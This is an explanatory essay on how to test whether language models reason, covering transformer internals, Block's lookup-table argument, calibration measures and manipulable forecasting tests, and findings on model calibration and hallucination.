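# Testing whether language models reason: statistical calibration and internal structure

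## What it means to ask whether a language model reasons

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. These models solve mathematics and programming problems that people solve by reasoning, and researchers disagree about whether the models also reason or reach the same answers in some other way.

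Two kinds of test are relevant to whether a language model reasons. A behavioural test uses only the model's inputs and outputs, including the probabilities it assigns. For example, researchers can check whether claims the model gives a 70% probability turn out to be true about 70% of the time. An internal test reads or changes the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. The two kinds of test can support different conclusions about the same model. Understanding why requires a rough idea of what is inside a language model and a fairly exact definition of "reasoning".

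### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, most of which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. In the first and longest stage of training, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text and adjust the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This task is called next-token prediction. A model can get better at it by memorising common phrases, picking up rough regularities, or working out the answer, and training reinforces whichever improves the prediction.

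Training adjusts a very large set of numbers called the weights, which stay the same from one question to the next. The activations are the numbers the model computes from the weights and a particular input, so they change with every question.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which every token starts out as a long list of numbers and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things to the list. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text: for each pair of positions, a head computes how much the one should take from the other. A second component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the list at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation,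 with h for the lists that enter the layer:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Both components add to the existing lists, so the lists at any layer are the sum of the starting lists and everything that earlier components added. This makes internal tests much easier, because a researcher can separate the sum into its terms and examine what one head contributed. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token. If the text is "27 + 48 =", the prediction can depend on both numbers only if the attention heads bring information about them to that final position.

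Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model writes attempts at a task, a procedure scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Mathematics and code suit this method because a program can often check the result.

Much of what the model writes in such training is chain of thought, the text between a question and the final answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, it began in 2022 as a prompting technique. Models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the user gave them examples of written-out reasoning or just told them to think step by step. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first of a line of models trained to write out their reasoning routinely. Each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so the text can serve as scratch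 paper. Researchers dispute whether it actually does.

### Four claims that go by one name

Reasoning here means reaching a conclusion through intermediate steps that support it. Quanta Magazine gives much the same definition. The steps must both support the conclusion and produce it. If a pupil copies the right answer, "75", from a neighbour and then writes out correct working, the steps support the answer but did not produce it.

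People who say that a model reasons may nevertheless mean any of four things:

1. Its answers to some set of problems are right.
2. Its answers stay right on new kinds of problem, unlike the ones in its training.
3. It gets those answers by computing the intermediate quantities that the problem calls for, and using them.
4. It does all of this across many subjects.

Each claim includes the ones above it and adds something. A high mark in a mathematics exam shows that the model can do that exam, but leaves the other three claims open. The last claim, general reasoning, means correctly applying sound steps to unfamiliar problems in many fields. It is usually the claim people care about, and the one that a single test is furthest from establishing.

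### A table and a procedure

Two machines can add whole numbers from 0 to 99 in different ways. One stores a table of all 10,000 sums. Given 27 + 48, it looks up row 27, column 48 and prints the entry, 75. The other carries digits, as children learn to do. It adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 2, 4 and 1 to get 7, and prints 75. If neither machine has a fault, they give the same answer to every question in the range. A tester who put all 10,000 questions to both would learn the whole function they compute, meaning which output goes with which input, but nothing about the mechanism, meaning the procedure that produces the output from the input.

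A sum outside the range, such as 127 + 248, distinguishes the table from the carrying machine. The table has no row for 127. The carrying machine moves on to the next column and gets 375, provided that its builder did not limit it to two columns.

The tester could also open up the machines. In the table, she would find 75 in one cell, and changing it would change only one answer. In the other machine, she would find a place that holds the carry. If she held the carry from the units column at 0, 27 + 48 would come out as 65, and every other sum whose units add up to ten or more would also be exactly ten too low. Such sums make up 4,500 of the 10,000. The carry is an intermediate quantity in the sense of the third claim, and these errors show that the machine was using it.

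Neither method is foolproof. A table of a million entries would pass the three-digit test, and a tester who sees only answers can never fully rule out a bigger table. But each further digit multiplies the table's size by a hundred, so the required table quickly becomes very large.

Looking inside a system can also mislead us if we take the presence of a table as proof that the system isn't adding. The computer scientist Hector Levesque, in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), describes a procedure that cuts long numbers into two-digit chunks, looks up each pair of chunks in a table of 100 rows and 100 columns, and carries between chunks. The table holds the same 10,000 sums as before, but here it is one part of a method that works for numbers of any length. Levesque calls this addition in base 100, and he seems clearly right. People who add by hand also rely on a memorized table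 of single-digit sums. Whether a system is adding depends on how the rest of its procedure uses the table's entries.

Behaviour can still provide evidence about mechanism. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, accept that success at a task does not reveal how a system does it, since many algorithms can compute the same function. But they object to a sharp division between behavioural and mechanistic study, because unusual cases and patterns of failure can indicate a particular algorithm. In the adding machines, misprints in a table produce scattered wrong answers, while a faulty carry produces thousands that are all wrong by the same amount. This kind of evidence is available only if the machine fails somewhere.

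### Block's machine and the objection from size

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block made the general form of this argument, using conversation instead of sums. He attacked the view that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. That view is drawn from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. By "intelligence" Block means having thought or reason at all, not having more of it than someone else.

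Block's counterexample relies on the fact that only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing. In it, a large team of programmers lists every such conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, and a machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one, and prints the second sentence. When the judge types again, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and it continues this way for the hour. It would reply sensibly to anything, but it only searches a list, and Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The wit in its replies belongs to the programmers who thought of them. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on the processing behind it, a doctrine Block calls psychologism.

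Block's view still allows that processing unlike ours can be intelligent. He imagines Martians who talk and trade with us for years and turn out to have quite different psychological mechanisms, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. He denies that the string-searching machine is intelligent because its processing is so poor, but he admits that he cannot say much about what the missing "richness" consists in. Anyone who wants to look inside a language model for reasoning faces the same difficulty, because Block gives a clear example of processing that would not count but does not specify what would.

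Block considers the objection that nobody could build his machine. If there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour-long conversation contains a hundred sentences, the machine's list would need 10^1500 conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that this makes no difference because he is attacking a view about what intelligence is, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such a view.

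Levesque is not satisfied with this. He imagines a person who cannot add but has a book that gives the sum of any twenty ten-digit numbers. Twenty such numbers fit on a page, but the book would need 10^200 entries, and by his count the universe has only about 10^100 atoms. Even a book for two ten-digit numbers would need 10^20 entries, roughly the most anyone could build when he wrote. With a pamphlet that explains carrying, the person could get the same sums. Levesque therefore argues that once the task is large enough, the only way to get the answers right is to actually add, by taking the numbers apart, working on the pieces and putting the results together.

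Others have objected to different parts of Block's argument. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the table lacks intelligence. He imagines that scientists one day have a working computational model of a human mind, and that an automatic procedure converts this program, step by step, into an enormous table of its replies, without programmers writing them. McDermott thinks one should grant the table whatever mental states one would grant the original program.

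Block's argument seems to survive the objection from size as a point of logic. As Block points out, someone who says "sensible replies are enough, provided that the machine does not need an impossibly large memory" has already put a condition on what goes on inside. But Levesque's argument is more useful for testing an actual machine, because it considers only mechanisms that fit in a finite memory, rather than all conceivable ones. Given that limit, good behaviour over a wide enough range rules out some mechanisms.

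This helps less with a language model than one might hope, for two reasons. The first is that examination questions are not random. Levesque considers a book that holds only 10^20 of the 10^200 answers, and notes that a list of numbers chosen at random would practically never be in it. But people write examination questions that resemble ones other people have written, and the model has trained on a great many of those. Sometimes the training text contains the test itself, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that even a single copy can raise a model's score on that test.

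The other reason is that a huge table is not the only alternative to reasoning. Block mentions a smaller machine that would combine a modest store of conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words. If the user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the machine could ask what else came to mind about the father. Such rules take up almost no room, so an argument about size does not exclude them. The corresponding worry about language models is that they use shortcuts, rules that give right answers on the test problems without the inference those problems were meant to require. A trained model may well contain stored answers, shortcuts and sound procedures, and use different ones for different questions. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can behave identically on a test while one relies on something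 robust and the other on something brittle.

### Who can run which test

Anyone with an account can put questions to a commercial model, change the wording, and count how often the answers are right. Some developers also let users see the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, which the most direct tests of its confidence require. But internal tests require researchers to read the activations while the model runs and, for the stronger experiments, to alter them. Outsiders usually cannot do this with a commercial model because developers keep the weights of their leading models private.

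The companies also withhold some of the text their models produce. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI has not published the raw chains of thought of its reasoning models since 2024, and that Google DeepMind and Anthropic follow the same policy. When an OpenAI model solved a well-known open geometry problem in May 2026, the company released a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, which two human experts had prepared with help from another OpenAI model. An outsider who reads such a summary sees neither the model's computation nor its original chain of thought.

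Independent researchers therefore study internal structure mostly in open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. These models are often smaller than the best commercial systems. The researchers whom Quanta Magazine interviewed all granted that failures found in some models, especially small open ones, may not occur in the newest products. Likewise, if someone finds a tidy carrying procedure inside a small open model, a larger model that gives the same answers may not work the same way, and often only its developer can check.

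## What passing a calibration test proves

A model is calibrated if about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability. Most of the theory about calibration tests comes from work on human forecasters, typically weather forecasters who announce a chance of rain every day.

With a language model, the tester first has to decide what counts as the probability of an answer. On a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single token (A, B, C or D), so the tester can use that token's probability. Open questions are harder because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) samples many answers to the same question, groups them by meaning, and takes the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 70 of 100 sampled answers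 mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 0.7.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the N claims into bins by stated probability, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. For each bin b, she finds the number of claims n_b, their average stated probability p_b, and the fraction f_b that are true. Then

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |f_b − p_b|

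The result depends on how the tester bins the forecasts. Suppose half the claims are true and a forecaster gives every claim 0.5. His ECE is zero. If he instead gives 0.501 to the true claims and 0.499 to the false ones, and the tester makes a separate bin for each stated value, the ECE jumps to 0.499, although each forecast has moved by only 0.001. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a "smooth" calibration error, which changes only slightly when the forecasts do.

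More seriously, ECE doesn't measure how well forecasts separate true claims from false ones. Suppose 70 of 100 claims are true. Forecaster A gives every claim a probability of 0.7. Forecaster B gives 0.9 to 60 claims, of which 54 are true, and 0.4 to the other 40, of which 16 are true. Both have an ECE of zero, but B's forecasts are more useful.

The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. A's score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. B's squared gaps average 0.09 for the 60 claims at 0.9 and 0.24 for the 40 claims at 0.4, so its score is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.15.

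If all the forecasts in a bin are the same, the Brier score splits exactly into three terms, where f is the fraction of all claims that are true:

Brier = Σ_b (n_b / N)(p_b − f_b)² − Σ_b (n_b / N)(f_b − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second is resolution, which measures how far the forecaster separates groups of claims that are mostly true from groups that are mostly false. The last is base-rate uncertainty, which depends only on the claims, not on the forecaster. The table adds forecaster C, who gives 0.75 to all 70 true claims and 0.25 to all 30 false ones.

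| Forecaster | ECE | Squared calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.0625 |

C has the worst calibration and by far the best Brier score. He can tell every true claim from every false one, but he gives them the wrong probabilities. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) uses a similar example to argue that testers should judge experts by the Brier score instead of by calibration alone. It also shows that wrong probabilities are easy to correct. Someone who knows nothing about the weather can take another person's rain forecasts and replace each one with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by as much as the original calibration error. This method can't supply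 the resolution, because that takes some knowledge of which days are alike.

### Why training favours calibration

Next-token training rewards accurate probabilities. The quantity it reduces, called the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the training text. Suppose that in some context a particular token comes next in a fraction p of cases, and the model gives it probability q. Considering only whether that token comes next, the average loss is

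L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and its slope is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q). The slope is negative when q is below p, zero when q equals p, and positive when q is above p, so the loss is lowest at q = p. If p is 0.7, the loss is 0.611 at q = 0.7, 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.765 at q = 0.9. The same holds for a whole vocabulary: the average loss is lowest when the model outputs the true conditional probability of every token. A model that did this everywhere would be calibrated, because among all the cases where it output 0.7, the token would come next 70% of the time.

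Often these probabilities depend on something the text does not state. Imagine a program that picks either a fair coin or a two-headed coin, each with probability 1/2, and prints the results of repeated tosses. After one head, Bayes' rule gives the two-headed coin a probability of 2/3, so the probability of another head is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. This is an example of a posterior predictive distribution, the probabilities for the next observation given the data so far. If θ stands for the hidden fact, here the choice of coin, the general formula is

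P(next | data) = Σ_θ P(next | θ) × P(θ | data)

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) proves that a model trained on many such tasks reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy when it outputs exactly this distribution.

The theorem specifies the function but not the mechanism that computes it. One model could use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the two coins, while another could store the fact that, in the training text, a first head was followed by a second five times in six. Both would output 5/6 and have the same loss. Agarwal and colleagues note that the result holds for any architecture but does not settle whether a particular architecture can represent or learn the function.

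Real training also stops before reaching the lowest possible loss, and a restricted model may never get near it. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. The true probability is 0 on the left, 0.5 in the middle and 1 on the right. The curve cannot follow these steps, so even the best-fitting one is badly miscalibrated. A flat prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

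Błasiok and colleagues then prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs would lower its loss, which is a much weaker condition than having the lowest possible loss. For example, if only 70% of the claims given a probability of 0.8 are true, changing every 0.8 to 0.7 lowers the loss. A large neural network could carry out such a relabelling with a few more layers, so they expect thorough training to have made any such improvement already. They present this expectation as a heuristic, not a proof. It also assumes that changes that lower the loss on the training data lower it on new data. The failure of that assumption may explain why earlier image classifiers, which were trained to fit small datasets exactly, were poorly calibrated.

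*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the idea to a single adjustment, which multiplies every response probability above a certain threshold by the same factor. Showing that this adjustment yields no gain guarantees less than a low ECE does.

Relabelling is harder for a model that writes its answer one token at a time. To become less confident in Paris, the model has to lower the probability of every wording that means Paris, starting with the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training can achieve this only if the model can predict, before it starts to write, how likely it is to give each answer. They therefore expect calibration in models that are trained only on next-token prediction and answer directly, but not after reinforcement learning, which optimises something other than cross-entropy, or when the answer emerges only at the end of a chain of thought. Their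 experiments agree with these predictions, though they have fully proved only one of the argument's three steps.

Calibration in this sense does not make a model truthful. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a suitably calibrated pretrained model must invent facts at a certain rate. The result applies to arbitrary facts whose truth cannot be determined from the training data. The paper finds no comparable statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, so arithmetic errors need another explanation.

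### How an ignorant forecaster can pass

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid showed that, whatever process generates the outcomes, a forecaster who announces the true probabilities will, with probability 1, be calibrated in the long run. A long record of miscalibration is therefore strong evidence that a forecaster is not reporting the true probabilities. But passing a calibration test would be equally strong evidence that a forecaster knows those probabilities only if forecasters who don't know them reliably failed.

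A forecaster who knows no meteorology can pass some calibration tests. One undemanding test compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, point out that a forecaster can pass it using only his own record, by announcing a probability of 1 whenever his average forecast so far is too low and 0 whenever it is too high.

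A full calibration test is harder to fool because it checks each forecast value separately. Any fixed rule fails on some sequence of weather, such as one where it rains on exactly the days when the rule gives a probability of rain below one half. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can avoid this failure by randomising. For any desired precision, some randomised procedure will almost surely be calibrated to that precision, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

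Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, gives a version with only two forecasts, 1/4 and 3/4. With forecasts this coarse, calibration requires only that it rain on at most half of the 1/4 days and at least half of the 3/4 days. The forecaster keeps two running totals:

E = rainy 1/4 days − half of all 1/4 days

D = half of all 3/4 days − rainy 3/4 days

A positive E means too much rain on the 1/4 days, and a positive D means too little on the 3/4 days. If D is zero or negative, the forecaster announces 3/4, since those days have not had too little rain. If E is zero or negative, he announces 1/4. When both are positive, he announces 1/4 with probability D/(D + E) and 3/4 otherwise, so he is more likely to choose the forecast with the smaller error.

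Suppose E is 2 and D is 1, so E² + D² is 5. The forecaster announces 1/4 with probability 1/3 and 3/4 with probability 2/3. If it rains, either E rises to 2.5 (probability 1/3) or D falls to 0.5 (probability 2/3). If it stays dry, either E falls to 1.5 (probability 1/3) or D rises to 1.5 (probability 2/3). With these probabilities, the average new value of E² + D² is 5.25 whether or not it rains.

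The same calculation works for any positive E and D. If we count a negative total as zero, the sum of squares grows by at most 1/4 a day on average. After 10,000 days the sum averages at most 2,500, so the combined error is typically no more than about 50 days in 10,000, and this proportion keeps shrinking as more days pass. The weather may depend on everything that happened up to yesterday, as long as it does not depend on today's random draw. The same method works for finer forecasts but requires more totals.

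More checks do not help much. A tester might also compare forecasts with frequencies on even-numbered days or on days after rain. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* (Lehrer, 2001) proved that a forecaster who knows the list of checks can pass them all at once, even if the list is infinite, as long as its entries can be numbered.

Other tests share this weakness. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that reaches a verdict in finite time, if the test passes anyone who states the true probabilities, whatever those are, with probability at least 1 − ε. The ignorant forecaster passes with almost the same probability on every sequence. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature. If Nature had to announce its probabilities first, the forecaster could repeat them and pass with probability at least 1 − ε. The minimax theorem of game theory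 then implies that some randomised strategy does almost as well even if the forecaster has to move first.

*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) describes a test that is especially easy to pass without knowing anything about the weather. The forecaster assigns a probability to every possible sequence of ten wet or dry days, and passes if he gave the actual sequence a higher probability than a benchmark forecast. He can pick one of the 1,024 sequences at random, give it probability zero, and give each of the others a probability slightly above its benchmark. He then fails only if the sequence he picked occurs.

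Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests with no time limit, provided that the tester uses only the outcomes and forecasts so far. Both extensions, like Foster and Vohra's theorem, assume that the forecaster knows how he will be judged.

### Tests that resist manipulation

A tester can do better if the forecaster must submit a complete theory in advance, giving his probabilities after every possible history. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that this permits tests that rarely reject the true theory and that no ignorant strategy can be sure of passing. Pomatto illustrates the idea with swans. Under any theory, the probability that the first n swans are all white and a later one is black approaches zero as n grows. The tester uses the submitted theory to find an n for which this probability is below ε, then rejects the theory if the first n swans are all white and a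 later one is black.

A forecaster with the true theory therefore fails with probability below ε. An ignorant forecaster may choose at random among several theories, but if a black swan appears right after as many white swans as the largest n among them, every theory he might have submitted fails. He can still pass by luck, for example if all swans are white, but no strategy lets him pass on every sequence. The tester needs the whole theory because n depends on what the forecaster would say after histories that have not occurred.

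A tester who sees only daily forecasts can also screen out ignorant forecasters if she accepts that some informed ones will fail. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) proposes a test in which the tester makes her own forecasts by updating a prior. A forecaster passes only if his forecasts eventually give the observed data a higher probability than hers do, and do not converge to hers too quickly. Under the tester's prior, an ignorant forecaster passes with probability zero. An informed forecaster fails only where the tester quickly learns the true probabilities herself, in which case she has little need of him. Pomatto also shows that tests can separate informed forecasters from ignorant ones if the tester can rule out enough of the possible probability laws beforehand, and gives an exact condition for this.

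### A model with frozen weights

Foster and Vohra's forecaster corrects himself every day, so he has to see each outcome and keep a record of how his earlier forecasts did. A language model that answers a thousand questions in separate conversations cannot run this two-total procedure, because its weights stay fixed and it cannot see in one conversation whether its earlier answers were right. The theorem therefore gives no direct reason to think that a calibrated model of this kind is ignorant. But if the tester puts the earlier questions, the model's forecasts and the correct answers into one long prompt, the model has a record it could, in principle, use to correct its numbers.

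Forecaster A is a more realistic worry. Feedback during training may teach a model that about 70% of a familiar type of claim are true, and it can then pass by giving 0.7 every time. Developers can also recalibrate a trained model by fitting a simple function to its outputs on held-out examples, which corrects the numbers without teaching the model anything about individual claims. Both methods rely on the test resembling the earlier examples. If only 40 of the next 100 claims are true, A's ECE rises from zero to 0.3. A frozen model passes a much harder test if it stays calibrated when the subject and the base rate change and also has good resolution. Even then, the test measures only its outputs, and a good set of shortcuts might produce the same numbers as inference.

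Freezing the weights also helps the tester. A fixed model assigns probabilities to the continuations of any text that fits in its input, including texts about things that never happened, so it is something like the complete theory that Olszewski and Sandroni want from a forecaster. A tester who can see the probabilities can check what the model would predict after a thousand white swan sightings without waiting for those sightings to happen.

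### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, work out what a tester gains from this kind of access. They imagine a medical board auditing a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years. The board receives patient files, each with an outcome attached. The outcomes are either what really happened or the results of random draws using the program's probabilities. The program passes if the board cannot tell which. Formally, for every checking procedure A in some chosen set,

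| Pr[A(patient, real outcome) = 1] − Pr[A(patient, simulated outcome) = 1] | ≤ ε

Forecaster A, who gave every claim a probability of 0.7, would fail if the tester could recognise the 60 claims to which B gave 0.9. The checking procedure could output 1 when a claim is in that group and true. It would then output 1 for 54% of all claims on the real outcomes, but for only 42% on outcomes simulated from A's forecasts.

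Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access. At the first, the board sees only files and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the program's prediction for each patient, and passing is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, or calibration within each of many groups as well as overall. At the third, the board may query the program about any patient, real or invented. At the fourth, it may read the code.

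A test can prove much more when the tester can ask about invented cases. Dwork and colleagues show this with problems about cliques, which are sets of people in a network who all know one another. Computer scientists believe that counting cliques gets much harder as the cliques get larger. But someone who can count cliques of four can easily count cliques of five by counting the cliques of four among each person's acquaintances, adding up the results, and dividing by five. A tester who has checked a program on cliques of four can therefore use the program's answers to check it on cliques of five, then six, and so on. She does little work at each step, but a program that passes every step must be able to solve the hardest problem on nearly all inputs.

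This resembles Levesque's argument that a large enough addition task rules out a stored table, but it is more precise. If the assumption about cliques is right, querying can rule out every program that does much less computation than the problem requires. It doesn't show which of the sufficiently powerful procedures the program uses. Because querying has this advantage over seeing only a sample of predictions, Dwork and colleagues argue that auditors of risk-scoring programs should at least be able to query them.

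With access to the code, the board can run stronger checks, but they still test whether the outcomes could have come from the program. Suppose that half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible computation can tell the two groups apart. A program that gives everyone a 50% chance of survival passes at every level of access. Its probability is wrong for every patient, and the board cannot discover this by reading the code.

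## How well calibrated language models are

How well calibrated a language model appears depends on how the tester measures its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to state their confidence, lists three common measures: the probability of the answer's tokens, the agreement among repeated answers, and a number the model writes when asked. These measures can differ widely even for a single question.

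### Measuring confidence

Suppose a tester asks a model for 27 × 48 a hundred times. In 60 attempts, the model writes that 27 × 50 is 1,350, subtracts 54 and gets the right answer, 1,296. In 25, it writes 1,340 instead and gets 1,286. The other 15 give various other answers. The most common answer, 1,296, appears in 60 of the 100 samples, so the model's confidence in it is 0.6 by the agreement measure.

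The token probability could be much higher. After the text "1,340 − 54 =", the model might give 1,286 a probability of 0.99. That is reasonable for the subtraction, but 1,286 is the wrong answer to the question. A token probability is conditional on all the earlier working, including any mistakes. If the tester asks the model how sure it is, it might write "90%".

This stated number is generated text, and *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) points out that it may reflect patterns in the training data, the wording of the prompt or the fluency of the preceding working. The tester also has to choose a scale. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes one prompt that asks for a two-digit decimal and another that asks for a single digit from 0 to 9. On the single-digit scale, 91% and 97% would probably both become 9. Still, users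 often have no other indication of the model's confidence.

Some methods mix the measures. *EpiCaR* (2026) asks the model whether its answer is correct and computes

c = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has probability 0.56 and "no" has 0.14, the confidence is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.14) = 0.8. *EpiCaR* calls this verbalized confidence, although it comes from token probabilities, so results reported as verbalized confidence are not always comparable.

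The right confidence also depends on when it is measured. *CALIBER* distinguishes a model's confidence before it starts thinking that it will solve the question from its confidence afterwards that a particular answer is correct. In the multiplication example, the right confidence beforehand is 0.6. Afterwards, it should ideally be close to 1 for the attempts that gave the answer 1,296 and close to 0 for the others.

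### How later training changes calibration

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that large models gave well-calibrated token probabilities on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether their own answers would be correct. This ability partly generalized to new kinds of question, but the predictions were less well calibrated there.

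OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that training after pretraining can worsen calibration. It plotted the probabilities the model gave to the answer options A to D against how often those options were correct. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but it became clearly less so after reinforcement learning.

Training that rewards only right answers may make a model less calibrated. Suppose that, on some type of question, A is right 70% of the time and B the other 30%. A model that picks A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3 is calibrated, but it answers correctly in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. If it always picks A, it is right 70% of the time. The training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, which no longer matches how often A is right.

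Nakkiran and colleagues made the broadest comparison, running more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level problems). They prompted each model to reply in a few words, in a full sentence or with a chain of thought. They then sampled 50 replies to every question and grouped them by meaning.

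Almost all the base models, which had only next-token training, were well calibrated when they answered without a chain of thought, including those with a billion weights or fewer. Among these base models, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Models that had further training were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The base version and a version with further next-token training on example conversations were fairly well calibrated. The third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation (training a model to favour the better of two answers), was much worse calibrated. This comparison is more informative than one between unrelated models because all three versions started from the same weights. The result fits the theory that the training objective affects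 calibration and that later training does not in itself spoil it.

Even for base models, the results apply only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect worse calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. If most people who write about a subject make the same mistake, a good predictor of text will give that mistake a high probability.

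### Confident errors and the rewards for guessing

Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model must invent some facts, and birthdays illustrate why. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, it can give each date a probability of 1/365 and be perfectly calibrated. But if it then writes down one date, it will almost certainly be wrong, and the sentence won't show how low the probability was. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, was asked for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The agreement measure would have revealed this uncertainty.

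The paper also derives a more general lower bound on errors. It uses the model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The test statements are half valid text from the training distribution and half random errors. If m is the fraction of these that the classifier gets wrong, V is the number of valid statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration at that one threshold, then

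error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

For one person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is very small. Pretraining also tends to make δ small. Therefore, a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must often write false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

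Other errors are not caused by missing facts. When the same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which writes long chains of thought, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. A calibration test scores a wrong birthday and a wrong letter count the same way, although the model could have worked out only the letter count by following a procedure.

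Later training could teach models to admit uncertainty, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the usual grading discourages this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined mark answers right or wrong and give no points for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. The paper proposes telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. A guess with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, which is worse than the 0 for "I don't know", while a guess with a 95% chance scores 0.5.

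This rewards a model for knowing when to answer, but it does not require an exact probability. Developers can get one by subtracting the squared gap between the stated confidence c and the outcome, as in the Brier score. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²]

which is highest at c = p. When p is 0.7, the model earns 0.49 by stating 0.7 and only 0.40 by stating 1. At c = p the reward comes to p², so the model also gains by getting more answers right.

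Several recent studies suggest that training can make models' stated confidence more accurate. *CALIBER* trains models to give accurate confidence both before and after thinking, and reports better calibration on mathematics and question-answering benchmarks without much loss of accuracy. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model trained for calibration stated low confidence in most of its wrong answers, and its accuracy on reasoning problems did not fall. The paper suggests that the model already contained a usable signal of uncertainty and that training mainly improved how well it put that signal into words. Part of the evidence comes from the model's activations, and assessing it requires the internal tests described later.

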